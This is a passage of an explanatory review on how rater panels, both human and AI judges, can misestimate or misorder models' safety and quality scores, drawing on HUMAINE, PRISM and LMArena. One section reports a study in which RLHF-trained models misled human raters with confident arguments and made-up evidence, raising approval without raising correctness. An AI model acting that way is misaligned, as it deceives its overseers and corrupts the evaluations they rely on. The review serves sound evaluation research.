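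Even that may be generous. Brennan's (1992) teaching module, *Generalizability Theory*, gives the standard way to estimate how much the rated things really differ. One step subtracts the interaction's mean square from the mean square for the things rated. For the emoji ratings, the result is negative, so the data contain no evidence of differences between the models that would remain with different raters. With only three raters, though, any estimate of how raters vary is rough.

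### When more raters don't help

The formulas above divide the raters' variances by n because a larger panel reduces the error from differences between raters that average out across their pool. Even a very large panel will still get the levels wrong if everyone in the pool shares a bias.

Suppose a company recruits raters from a pool that is, on average, 0.4 points harsher than the target population. The variance in individual severity is still 0.09. The average severity of a four-rater panel will typically differ from the pool's average by 0.15 points, and that of a 100-rater panel by 0.03 points. Adding raters therefore makes the scores more stable but leaves them about 0.4 points too low.

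The first kind of error is sampling error, and the second is shared pool bias. Neither reliability coefficient includes the shared bias, because both describe how well the panel represents its pool. With 100 raters, the reliability for levels in this example would be above 0.97, even though every level was wrong by 0.4 points. Brennan stresses that the investigator decides which raters are acceptable. One investigator might want essays marked by college teachers with doctorates in English, and another by high-school teachers. A coefficient calculated for the college teachers doesn't measure the reliability of the high-school teachers' scores.

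If the raters' shared bias is the same for every model, it shifts all the scores equally and the ranking stays the same. But raters can also share a preference that affects some models more than others, as the crowd workers who preferred literal translations did. Adding more workers from the same pool would have made the effect of that preference more consistent but no smaller.

Panels of AI judges have shared errors that researchers can measure. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine judges 1,000 items to label. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item. They were all wrong on 51. About half of those shared mistakes were needless uses of the label "contradiction", which was the right answer for only 16.5% of the items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula converts this into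 an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

With k = 9 judges and a correlation ρ of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. Adding more judges correlated to the same degree could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. Neither model family, prompt style nor training seed fully explained the judges' shared errors, so a panel that looks varied may still have them. Ignoring this overlap can make a result look firmer than it is. In one example, treating 1,000 votes as independent gave a test statistic of 2.03, just past the usual significance threshold of 1.96, while counting each pair of answers once gave 1.52.

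Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, which would make all the judges look wrong on the same items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested this by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, and the correlation hardly changed. But random flips can't imitate systematic mistakes. Both studies also counted errors on single items. Such errors change a ranking only if they affect some models more than others.

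Averaging helps only so much when raters have something in common, as Lin's depression raters show. Reliability for levels was 0.11 with one AI model, one prompt wording and one answer format, and it rose to only 0.53 after averaging over 11 models, five wordings and three formats. When every rater selected the same number of people, two raters disagreed on 18% of participants, while a rater and the participants' own questionnaires disagreed on 24%. Lin reads this as a sign that the raters depart from the questionnaire in the same direction.

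Combining raters can even make ratings worse. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), 16 AI models rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. The models' ratings correlated more closely with one another than with those of trained human observers, perhaps partly because the observers had watched videos of the lessons while the models only read the transcripts. Hardy and Kim also compared the ratings with how much each teacher's pupils had learned over the year, a measure that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the teaching. They tried pooling the models' judgments by requiring unanimous votes and by giving more weight to models with better benchmark results. Both methods made the ratings align less well with what the pupils had learned.

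## When does a biased panel get the order wrong?

A panel that labels answers safe or unsafe can make two kinds of mistake: it can miss unsafe answers, or it can flag safe ones. Its hit rate is the share of unsafe answers that it labels unsafe. Its false-alarm rate is the share of safe answers that it labels unsafe. These two rates and the model's true rate of unsafe answers determine the rate that the panel reports:

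$$\text{reported rate} = \text{hit rate} \times \text{true rate} + \text{false-alarm rate} \times (1 - \text{true rate})$$

Suppose 10% of a safer model's answers and 20% of a riskier model's answers are truly unsafe. A lenient panel catches 60% of unsafe answers and flags 2% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 answers from the safer model, it catches 60 of the 100 unsafe ones and flags 18 of the 900 safe ones, so it reports 78 answers, or 7.8%, as unsafe. A strict panel catches 95% of unsafe answers but also flags 15% of safe ones.

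| | Safer model | Riskier model | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Lenient panel | 7.8% | 13.6% | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Strict panel | 23% | 31% | 8 | 1.3 |

Both panels rank the models correctly, but they get each model's rate wrong, along with the gap and the ratio between the two rates. The strict panel adds 13 points to the safer model's rate and 11 to the riskier model's, because false alarms can come only from safe answers and the safer model has more of those. In the additive model from the previous section, this two-point difference would appear as rater-by-model interaction, even though the panel applies the same error rates to both models.

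### Constant error

The order survives in this example because each panel makes each kind of mistake equally often for both models. This condition is called constant error. Rearranging the formula shows why it protects the order:

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{false-alarm rate} + (\text{hit rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}) \times \text{true rate}$$

If the two error rates are the same for every model, the reported rate rises in a straight line with the true rate, as long as the panel flags unsafe answers more often than safe ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the same relationship for AI judges, with the reported gap equal to the true gap multiplied by the difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. That multiplier is 0.58 for the lenient panel and 0.80 for the strict one. A panel with a multiplier of 0.15 would shrink the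 ten-point gap to 1.5 points. It would still rank the models correctly given enough answers, but with only a few hundred, chance could easily reverse the order.

Now suppose the lenient panel still catches 60% of the safer model's unsafe answers but only 30% of the riskier model's. It reports an unsafe-answer rate of 7.6% for the riskier model and 7.8% for the safer one, so it ranks them in the wrong order.

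The closer the two models' true rates are, the less the hit rate for the riskier model has to fall to reverse their order. If the true rates were 10% and 12%, a hit rate of 50% for the riskier model would be enough. If the true rates were 5% and 60%, that hit rate would have to drop below 7%.

Because most answers are safe, a much smaller change in the false-alarm rate than in the hit rate can reverse the order. The strict panel's hit rate for the riskier model would have to fall from 95% to below 55% before that model looked safer. But the order would also reverse if the panel's false-alarm rate for the safer model rose from 15% to 24%. That might happen if the safer model carefully discussed dangerous subjects where the other model refused, and raters reacted to the subject. When harm is rare, checking which safe answers a panel flags is therefore at least as important as checking which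 unsafe ones it misses.

### Why error rates differ between models

A panel can apply the same standard to every answer and still have error that isn't constant across models, because models fail in different ways. Suppose a panel catches 90% of blatant harms and 30% of subtle ones, whichever model wrote them. Its hit rate is 60% for a model whose harms are half blatant and half subtle, and 30% for a model whose harms are all subtle. These hit rates flipped the order in the example above. Hiding the models' names would not help, since the raters here already ignore them.

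Harms can be hard to notice because they are technical, such as a wrong drug dose that only a pharmacist would catch, or because the writing is polished. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) generated outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity. They found that assertiveness distorted how people marked errors, and that people preferred the more assertive outputs. Raters may therefore miss more mistakes when a model writes more confidently.

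*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how much a panel's error rate can change between two versions of one model, one from before RLHF and one from after. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people are likely to approve of. The raters were 35 experienced readers, who judged answers to questions about long passages and had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who judged solutions to programming problems and had ten minutes per program. They were not told which version had produced an output, and they earned more for correct judgments.

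The table shows how often raters accepted a wrong output, counting only the problems that both versions got wrong. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model once with a reward based on ratings of this task and once with a reward based on general chatbot preferences.

| Task and training | Wrong outputs accepted, before | Wrong outputs accepted, after | Change in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
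| Questions, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | +6.0 points |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | +14.3 points |

With the general reward, the share of wrong answers that raters caught fell from about 53% to 30%, similar to the drop in the invented example. Approval rose in all three cases, although the models' correctness barely changed. Someone who relied on this panel would have concluded that training had made the model more accurate.

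Training made the model's mistakes harder to spot. Before training, its argument might start by supporting one answer and end up supporting the other. After training, its wrong answers came with consistent arguments and more convincing made-up evidence. Its programs were also harder to read, so raters relied on simple tests of their own, which faulty programs often passed. Less careful rating doesn't explain the result, because raters used the full three minutes for both versions' answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained model's.

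The study measured correctness, and the raters worked under time pressure, so its numbers don't transfer directly to safety ratings. But the same mechanism could easily affect safety ratings, because developers also train models on human judgments of safety, and some models have had more of this training than others.

### A reversal with known answers

Fiedler found that an AI judge reversed the order of two models on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The questions are multiple choice, so the models' true accuracy is known. Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71.8%. The judge, Mistral Large, saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct choice. Its ratings put Gemma at 69.9% and Qwen at 82.6%, so Gemma trailed by about 13 points instead of leading by about 5.

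On a separate set of the biology questions, Fiedler found that the judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. It also accepted about 65% of Gemma's wrong answers and 60% of Qwen's, which favoured Gemma, but not by enough to offset the gap on correct answers. Another judge, Gemma 4 31B, also reversed the order, so agreement between the two judges would have wrongly suggested that the order was correct.

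A judge can also get a comparison right by luck. On law questions, Gemma's true lead was 2.6 points, and ratings by Mistral Large, the judge, put it at 2.5. But Mistral Large was so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones that, with the same error rates for both models, its ratings would have shown a gap of less than half a point. It overestimated both models by similar amounts, and the errors happened to cancel. One correct comparison is therefore weak evidence that a judge will get the next one right.

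### What safe/unsafe labels can establish

Evaluators often have no known answers to check a panel against. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) ask in *LLMs Judging LLMs* what the ratings alone can establish in that case. They assume an unlimited number of rated answers, which removes chance error and leaves only uncertainty about how good the judge is.

For a scale with two grades, such as safe and unsafe, they prove that a single judge's ratings reveal the true order of the models if the judge has constant error and gives the "unsafe" label more often to unsafe answers than to safe ones. This follows from the straight line above, where a higher reported rate can come only from a higher true rate. The judge can be quite inaccurate, and its error rates don't need to be known. A related theorem covers AI judges that treat only their own answers differently, provided there are at least two judges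 and four models.

The same ratings don't determine the true rates. Reported rates of 23% and 31% could come from the strict panel if the true rates are 10% and 20%, or from a panel that makes no errors if the true rates are 23% and 31%. The order is the same in both cases, but an evaluator would need to know the panel's error rates to solve the formula for the true rates.

The condition about unsafe answers excludes panels that flag safe answers more often than unsafe ones. Such a panel would rank the models in exactly the reverse order, and no amount of its own data would reveal the error. Raters might judge this way if they misread the labels or objected to refusals more than to harmful help.

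Vossler and colleagues state their results for AI judges, but their argument uses only error rates, which human panels also have. If a majority vote decides each label, the relevant rates are the panel's hit rate and false-alarm rate. If the score is the average share of raters who say "unsafe", the relevant rates are the averages of the members' hit rates and false-alarm rates. Vossler and colleagues connect their work to older research on noisy human annotators and on medical tests with no perfect reference.

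As with differences in severity, the argument requires a crossed design, or else groups of raters with the same error rates.

Vossler and colleagues also work out when a panel whose error rates differ between models is still guaranteed to preserve their order, whatever the models' true rates. The panel must be at least as likely to flag an unsafe answer from the riskier model as one from the safer model, and the same must hold for safe answers. It must also flag the riskier model's unsafe answers at a higher rate than the safer model's safe ones. Under these conditions, unequal error rates can only widen the gap between the models. But checking the conditions requires already knowing which model is riskier, which is what the panel was meant to determine.

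A panel that fails this test can still get the order right. If the lenient panel caught 40% of the riskier model's unsafe answers, it would report 9.6% for that model and 7.8% for the safer one. The order would hold only because the true gap between the models was large enough to outweigh the difference in the share of unsafe answers the panel caught for each.

### Scales with three or more grades

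If a scale has a middle grade, a panel can rank models in the wrong order even when it makes the same errors on every model. Suppose raters give each answer 1 for unsafe, 2 for borderline or 3 for safe. Every answer from a steady model deserves a 2, while 55% of an erratic model's answers deserve a 1 and 45% deserve a 3. The panel grades 1s and 3s correctly but marks half of all 2s as 1. The steady model should average 2 and beat the erratic model's 1.9, but the panel's scores for it average only 1.5, so it ranks second.

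| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| True mean | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Mean from the panel | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The panel reverses the order of the models even though it makes the same error with every model. It marks down half of the answers that should score 2, and only the steady model has such answers.

More ratings would not reveal the mistake, because a flawless panel could produce the same ratings. The panel gives the steady model half 1s and half 2s, and the erratic model 55% 1s and 45% 3s. A flawless panel would do the same if the steady model's answers really were half 1s and half 2s, and in that case the erratic model would be better.

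Vossler and colleagues prove that a biased judge can get the order of answers wrong on any scale with three or more grades, even if the judge has constant error and gives the lowest grade less often to better answers. Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't remove the problem. The theorem shows this for some comparisons on each scale, not for all of them.

The proof is geometric. With two grades, each model is a point on a line whose ends are the judge's false-alarm rate and hit rate. Moving the ends doesn't change the order of the points. With three grades, each model is a point inside a triangle whose corners show how the judge typically grades answers that deserve a 1, a 2 or a 3. Moving one corner can change the order of the models, because it affects each model according to how many of its answers belong to that grade.

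The panel's average ratings show the same thing. Answers that merit 1, 2 and 3 receive 1, 1.5 and 3 on average, so the panel has in effect moved the middle grade closer to the bottom. If the averages were evenly spaced, for example at 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the panel would compress the scale but keep every model in order, with the steady model at 1.8 and the erratic one at 1.74.

Merging the grades afterwards doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an evaluator counts only 1s as unsafe. The true unsafe rates are then 0% for the steady model and 55% for the erratic one, while the panel reports 50% and 55%. If the panel marked 60% of 2s as 1s instead of 50%, the steady model would look less safe than the erratic one. The merged labels have only two grades, but the panel's error is no longer constant across the two models, because all of the steady model's acceptable answers are borderline and all of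 the erratic model's are clearly safe.

This limits how far the two-grade theorem applies in practice. Vossler and colleagues see it as a formal basis for the common belief that AI judges work better with two grades than with several. It provides that basis if the panel finds every model's safe answers equally easy to recognise, and every model's unsafe answers too, but answers with the same yes-or-no label can vary widely in how hard they are to judge.

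### When the order is safe anyway

Some comparisons don't depend on how a panel spaces the grades. Write r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the panel's average rating of answers that merit 1, 2 and 3. With constant error, a model's mean rating is:

$$r_1 + (r_2 - r_1) \times \text{share meriting 2 or more} + (r_3 - r_2) \times \text{share meriting 3}$$

If the panel gives better answers higher ratings on average, both differences in brackets are positive. A model with a larger share of answers at or above each cut-off therefore gets the higher mean, however unevenly the panel spaces the grades. The order of the steady and erratic models can depend on that spacing because each leads at one cut-off. All of the steady model's answers merit at least a 2, compared with 45% of the erratic model's, but only the erratic model has any 3s.

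The lead has to exist in the answers' true grades, which the panel's ratings may not show accurately. If the panel marked 90% of 2s as 1, it would give at least a 2 to only 10% of the steady model's answers but to 45% of the erratic model's. The erratic model would then appear to lead at both cut-offs despite being worse. Checking some borderline answers against trusted labels would expose this error, but collecting more ratings from the same panel would not.

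A panel can also get the order right when its error varies between models, if the models' scores are far enough apart. If one model earns mostly 1s and another mostly 3s, a panel would have to be extremely inconsistent to reverse them. Vossler and colleagues tested how well the order holds on five benchmarks, using a statistical model that let the judges' errors vary more and more between the rated models. The correlation between the original and later estimated rankings stayed above 0.95 for GPQA (difficult science questions), MTBench (conversations) and SummEval (summaries), but fell to 0.86 for Omni-MATH (competition mathematics problems) and 0.77 for MMLU Pro.

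The number of grades on the scale doesn't explain this pattern. MMLU Pro's answers are either right or wrong, yet its ranking was the most sensitive, while MTBench used a five-point scale and its ranking stayed stable. MTBench had few models, and they fell into clear tiers, while the models on Omni-MATH clustered together.

The usual error bars don't warn of these problems, because they allow for chance but not for the judges' mistakes. When Vossler and colleagues compared standard 95% intervals for each model's rank with the true ranks, the intervals contained the true rank for 56% of models on GPQA, 47% on MMLU Pro and 37% on Omni-MATH. (For Omni-MATH, the "true" ranks came from AI judges that could see a reference solution, so they are less certain.)

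### When a majority vote reverses the order

The rule for combining ratings changed the leading model in *K-Bench*, and it can reverse a ranking even if no rater makes a mistake. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) shows this for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, such as a model that flags comments breaking a site's rules. A classifier's score is the share of items on which it matches the human labels.

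In their example, 90% of people would flag any given comment in a group that makes up 35% of all comments, and 30% would flag any other comment. One classifier flags everything, and another flags nothing. If one randomly chosen person supplies the answer for each comment, the classifier that flags everything scores 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.3, or 51%, and the one that flags nothing scores 49%.

With a majority vote of three people, the chance of a "flag" verdict rises from 90% to 97.2% for the first kind of comment and falls from 30% to 21.6% for the rest. The classifier that flags everything now scores 48.1%, below the 51.9% for the one that flags nothing. Larger panels widen this reversed gap, because when raters split 70–30, the majority of a large panel almost always sides with the 70%.

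The same arithmetic applies when people rate a model's own answers. Suppose 30% of people would call each answer from a borderline model unsafe. Nobody objects to 70% of a blatant model's answers, but 90% of people would call each of the other 30% unsafe. Averaged over individual raters, the borderline model looks less safe, with an unsafe rate of 30% against the blatant model's 27%. With a majority vote of three raters, the borderline model looks safer, at 21.6% against 29.2%.

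Which order is right depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Resnick and colleagues distinguish tasks with an objective answer from tasks meant to measure people's judgments. If radiologists disagree about whether a scan shows a tumour, someone is wrong, but people who disagree about whether a joke is funny can all be right. Content moderation can be either kind of task. One analyst may think each post has a correct verdict under the site's policy, while another may think a post is more dehumanising if 90% of people find it so than if 60% do.

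For subjective targets, Resnick and colleagues prove that scoring against one randomly chosen rater at a time gives the right scores and the right order on average. Extra raters are still useful, but the evaluator should score against each rater's labels separately and average the results, instead of first combining the labels by vote. Resnick and colleagues recommend the same approach for an objective target if mistakes on obvious cases matter more than mistakes on borderline ones. For example, a hospital may face more blame for missing a tumour that nearly every radiologist would have seen.

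For objective targets where all mistakes matter equally, it is best to find out the truth, for example from a biopsy. When that isn't possible, a majority vote often brings scores closer to their true levels. In one simulation, raters were right on 80% of positive items and 70% of negative ones. A classifier that was right 99% of the time scored 74% against a single rater and 88% against a majority of five.

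A larger panel can get the order wrong where a single rater gets it right. Resnick and colleagues construct a case in which one classifier is truly better, by 74% to 64%. Single raters put it ahead by 61.5% to 61.4%, while a majority of three puts it behind by 63.1% to 63.3%. These margins are so small that in practice the order would usually come down to chance, and neither method shows anything near the true ten-point difference. The case shows that a larger panel isn't always safer, but it's a weak reason to prefer single raters when the question has a correct answer.

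Averaging over individual raters doesn't remove a bias that the whole pool shares. Resnick and colleagues cite earlier research in which algorithms that did well against labels from crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk did worse against labels from other groups.

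## Do different groups of people rank chatbots differently?

People can prefer different answers without anyone being wrong. If younger users like chatty models and older users like formal ones, panels drawn from the two groups will rank the models differently, even if everyone rates carefully. Two large studies recruited people by background to see how much such differences affect rankings.

### HUMAINE

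*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a public ranking of chatbots based on the preferences of 23,404 people in the US and UK. The researchers recruited people in 22 groups, defined by country and by age, ethnicity or political allegiance. Each participant picked a topic and sent every message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant chose an overall winner or declared a tie, and compared the models on four narrower qualities, such as reasoning and communication style.

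Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall among the study's 28 models, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. Petrova and colleagues compared each model's rank within a group with its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by about 9.3 places on average, so the age groups agreed a good deal. But two age groups can differ from each other by more than 2.8 places if one ranks a model above its overall place and the other ranks it below.

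A model's rank can depend heavily on the age of the people rating it. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth in the US and tenth in the UK among those aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older users, ranking first with them in both countries. Prolific, the company behind HUMAINE, notes that some other models perform very consistently across groups.

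HUMAINE is much less informative about safety. When participants compared models on "Trust, Ethics & Safety", 65% of the comparisons were ties, compared with 10% when they chose an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely give people a reason to judge. People were looking for information in 71.5% of the conversations. If two models both explain a recipe correctly, people have little reason to trust one more than the other.

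All three authors work for Prolific, which recruits paid research participants. The company therefore benefits if customers believe that a panel's make-up matters. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* promotes the leaderboard alongside the company's pool of "verified participants". But the data are public, so other researchers can check the analysis.

Hiding the models' names also matters, because age groups prefer different brands. In a YouGov survey of Americans who had recently used generative AI, 10.6% of Gen Z preferred Claude and 4.4% preferred Copilot, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Brand Preference Now Splits By Generation*. Among Baby Boomers and older people, 1.4% preferred Claude and 12.3% preferred Copilot. Those preferences could come from advertising or from which tool came with someone's computer, as well as from the quality of the answers.

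### Three reasons for a change of rank

A model's rank can differ between two groups because the groups have different preferences, ask about different things, or have given too few ratings to separate closely matched models.

Different prompts can reverse a ranking even if the groups have identical tastes. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of cooking conversations and 40% of political ones, whoever is judging. If younger people talk about cooking 80% of the time and politics 20%, A wins 56% of their comparisons. If older people do the opposite, A wins only 44% of theirs.

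Two groups can also favour different models by chance. If two models are equally good, each group's majority is like a coin toss, so the groups will disagree about half the time.

Separating tastes from topics requires both groups to rate the same conversations, as they do in some safety studies. In HUMAINE, each person chose a topic and was the only one to rate the resulting conversation. The statistical model behind the rankings estimates the effects of age, ethnicity and politics together, which helps keep a political difference from being mistaken for an age difference, but it doesn't adjust for topic. Petrova and colleagues had an AI model label each conversation by subject and task, but they used the labels only to describe the data. Magistral's lower rank among older users could therefore reflect their tastes, their topics, or both.

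The topic of the prompts can affect rankings. LMArena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) found that LMArena's rankings differ substantially between categories of prompt.

Chance could explain some of the differences between groups' rankings in HUMAINE. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, an average of only about five to seven for each of the 378 possible pairs of the 28 models. The statistical model compensates by combining information across pairs and groups, which pulls each group's estimates towards the overall ones. Even so, many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable, and a few votes could move one of them several places.

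Chance is unlikely to explain the whole age effect, though. The age groups were about as large as the political and ethnic groups, but ranks differed about twice as much between age groups. Magistral also ranked lower among older raters in both countries.

### PRISM

An older study, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), covers more of the world and collects ratings as well as preferences. It surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023, and 1,396 of them then talked to a selection of 21 models. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the rankings are out of date.

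Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to have six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about a controversial subject. Up to four randomly chosen models answered the opening message in about 50 words each. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. To rank the models, Kirk and colleagues compared the ratings in pairs and counted scores within five points of each other as a tie.

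Some models' ranks changed a lot between regions. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's palm-2 was four places lower among people in the US, llama-7b was seven places lower in Asia, and mistral-7b was seven places higher in Africa.

PRISM partly controls for prompts by ranking models using only people who held equal numbers of each type of conversation. This matters because zephyr-7b did well on controversial subjects but not in open conversations, while claude-2 did the reverse. People still chose their own topics within each type. Those over 55 asked about elections and travel more often than those under 25, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people in almost every other region.

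These differences in topic were fairly small. Kirk and colleagues found that only about 11% of the links they tested between a person's background and a topic were statistically significant. On average, background and conversation type together explained 3% of the variation in whether someone chose a given topic. Topics are therefore less likely to explain large changes in rank, but this doesn't rule them out, because two people can ask very different questions about the same topic.

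Chance is a bigger problem. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people from the whole group, almost any of the top ten models could come out ahead. The full ranking uses about 168 contests for each pair of models, while a sample of 100 people provides about 14 per pair. If the contests were independent, the standard error of a win rate near 50% would be about 4 percentage points with 168 contests and 13 with 14, so in the smaller sample a model that truly wins 55% of the time would often appear to lose.

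The regional rankings have the same weakness. Kirk and colleagues planned for at least 300 people each in the UK and the US, which left no more than about 900 for all the other regions together. The seven-place changes are also the largest across many models and several regions, and picking out the largest changes tends to exaggerate differences. These changes show that regional rankings were unstable in this data, but they're weak evidence that Africans in general preferred mistral-7b.

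### Choosing a model from a narrow panel

Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when one group's ratings are used to choose a model for everyone. They drew a panel of 100 people from the US sample, found the model the panel rated highest on average, and looked up how everyone else had rated it. They repeated this many times with panels drawn from the full sample and with panels of only men, only white people, or only people aged 45 and over.

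The full US sample generally liked the models picked by panels of men less than those picked by mixed panels. The choices of white panels appeared slightly better for the US sample as a whole, but worse for people who were not white. A panel that does well by the population average may therefore still be a poor choice for a minority of users.

The chance of picking a model that people liked less also rose as the panel shrank from 100 people to 50, 20 and 10. A small panel is therefore risky even if it is representative.

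No panel's ranking could have matched everyone's preferences. When the most popular model in the US appeared with three others, people gave it the top rating at most 45% of the time, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this test can't separate differences in taste from differences in topic. Men may have picked a different model because they liked different answers, or because they had different conversations and the model they picked was good at those. Either reason is a problem for a company that wants to satisfy its users. The company would fix a difference in taste by recruiting a broader panel, but it could fix a difference in topic by giving its existing panel a broader set of prompts.

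### How often do groups prefer opposite models?

In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from LMArena and HUMAINE. For each pair of models, they estimated how often two randomly chosen groups would prefer different models, with larger groups more likely to be chosen. They call such a disagreement a preference reversal.

LMArena doesn't record who its voters are, so Khalaf and colleagues grouped the votes by prompt language (English, Polish, Russian or Chinese). The table shows the five most divided pairs among 23 models, with the number of votes from each language in brackets.

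| Models compared | Languages preferring the first | Languages preferring the second | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Opus 4 | Chinese (5), Polish (17), Russian (10) | English (54) | 46.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 | Chinese (8), Polish (13), Russian (13) | English (64) | 45.3% |
| Mistral Medium, Llama 4 Maverick | English (127) | Chinese (19), Polish (30), Russian (14) | 44.3% |
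| o4 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro | English (115) | Chinese (10), Polish (28), Russian (11) | 41.9% |
| Qwen3 30B, Sonnet 3.7 | Chinese (10), Polish (20) | English (64), Russian (8) | 41.5% |

The rates in the table are close to 50%, the highest possible. Each equals 2 × s × (1 − s), where s is the share of a pair's votes that come from languages preferring the first model. In the top row, 32 of the 86 votes come from languages that prefer Gemini, so the rate is 2 × 0.372 × 0.628, or 46.7%.

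The formula also explains why English is alone on its side in four of the five rows. English supplies more than half of the votes, so the rate is highest when every other language is on the opposite side. A list of the most divided pairs will therefore tend to show English opposite all the other languages, even if English speakers have no unusual tastes.

Many pairs of models also have too few votes to show which one a language group prefers. With only five Chinese votes, the worse model can easily win. If two models were equally good in every language, all three smaller groups would disagree with the English group about one time in eight by chance. If just 40 of the 253 pairs among the 23 models were evenly matched, we'd expect about five such disagreements by chance.

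Khalaf and colleagues ran another test that gives better evidence that some of the differences are real. They used 80% of the votes to look for mixes of models that would do as well as possible with whichever group liked them least. On the remaining 20%, the mixes chosen with more weight on this goal did better with the worst-served group. Patterns due only to chance shouldn't carry over to new votes. However, part of the gain may come from spreading the choice over several models, which also made the results less dependent on the particular votes used.

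Even a real difference between languages may reflect the models' writing more than the voters' tastes. If a model writes good English but clumsy Polish, a bilingual reader might agree with both groups of voters. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) also found that language accounts for much of the disagreement on LMArena, and that votes within one language are much more alike. Because the site doesn't identify voters, the study couldn't separate disagreement between people from inconsistency in one person's votes.

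HUMAINE does record who its participants are, and Khalaf and colleagues report substantial disagreement in its data between ethnic groups and between political groups. They show this only in a colour-coded chart of 15 models and don't give reversal rates. They also didn't analyse age, which had the largest effect in the original HUMAINE study. Because they reanalysed the same conversations, the participants' free choice of topics affects their results too.

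### What paired preferences leave out

HUMAINE and LMArena ask raters to choose between two answers, so they can test whether groups rank models differently but not whether one group scores all models more harshly. A person who thinks both answers are terrible may choose the same winner as a person who thinks both are excellent.

The formula that Petrova and colleagues use makes this explicit. If d is the difference between two models' skill and ν sets how common ties are, the chance that model A beats model B is:

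$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{e^{d}}{e^{d} + e^{-d} + \nu}$$

If both models improve by the same amount, d doesn't change, so neither do the predicted votes. HUMAINE's published score is the expected number of points a model would win if it played each of the other 27 once, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The average score is therefore always 13.5, however good or bad the models are.

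This is a serious limit for safety, because the 65% of ties on trust could come from pairs of safe models or pairs of unsafe ones. LMArena voters can mark a tie as "both bad", which gives a little information about levels, but Kirk and colleagues merged those votes with ordinary ties when they compared LMArena's rankings with PRISM's.

PRISM's ratings from 1 to 100 show how high people scored answers as well as how they ranked them. Kirk and colleagues found only very minor differences in scores between demographic groups. Individuals differed far more. In 40 cases, two or more people rated the same answer to the same prompt, and their highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. Three people gave an identical greeting scores of 1, 24 and 100. When one person rated identical answers from different models, the average gap was only 5.8 points, though these answers usually appeared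 side by side, which makes consistency easier. Most of the shared prompts were greetings, so these figures may not apply to harder questions.

These individual differences had almost no effect on the ranking. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted each person's scores for their usual level and spread, Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 1.0. Each participant rated about 14 of the 21 models on average, chosen at random, so harsh raters lowered every model's average by a similar amount.

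The adjustment is harder to justify for score levels. Kirk and colleagues imagine one participant who scores two models' answers 75 and 70, and another who scores answers from the same models 5 and 20, with a similar pattern in all their conversations. The second participant may just be a harsh rater, or the models may serve that person badly, perhaps because they handle the person's culture or concerns poorly. Adjusting the scores is right in the first case, but in the second it removes evidence of a real failure, and the ratings can't show which case applies.

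For *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), new raters scored some of the PRISM answers that the original participants had already scored in their own conversations. The average score from people who read the answers differed from the participants' average by only 0.4 points. People who heard the answers as audio scored them 7.3 points higher than the participants had, and AI raters scored the written answers 10.3 points higher.

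## Do human safety graders agree on which model is safer?

HUMAINE revealed little about safety because ordinary conversations rarely gave people anything unsafe to judge. Safety researchers avoid this problem by writing prompts meant to draw out harmful answers and asking people to grade the results. Testing whether different people would rank the models in the same order requires two separate panels to grade the same outputs from several models. Only one of the safety studies below compared models and had two groups of people grade the same outputs, and it doesn't report how each group ranked the models. The other studies give indirect evidence, some suggesting that the order would hold and some giving reasons to doubt it.

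### Four raters of disability harm

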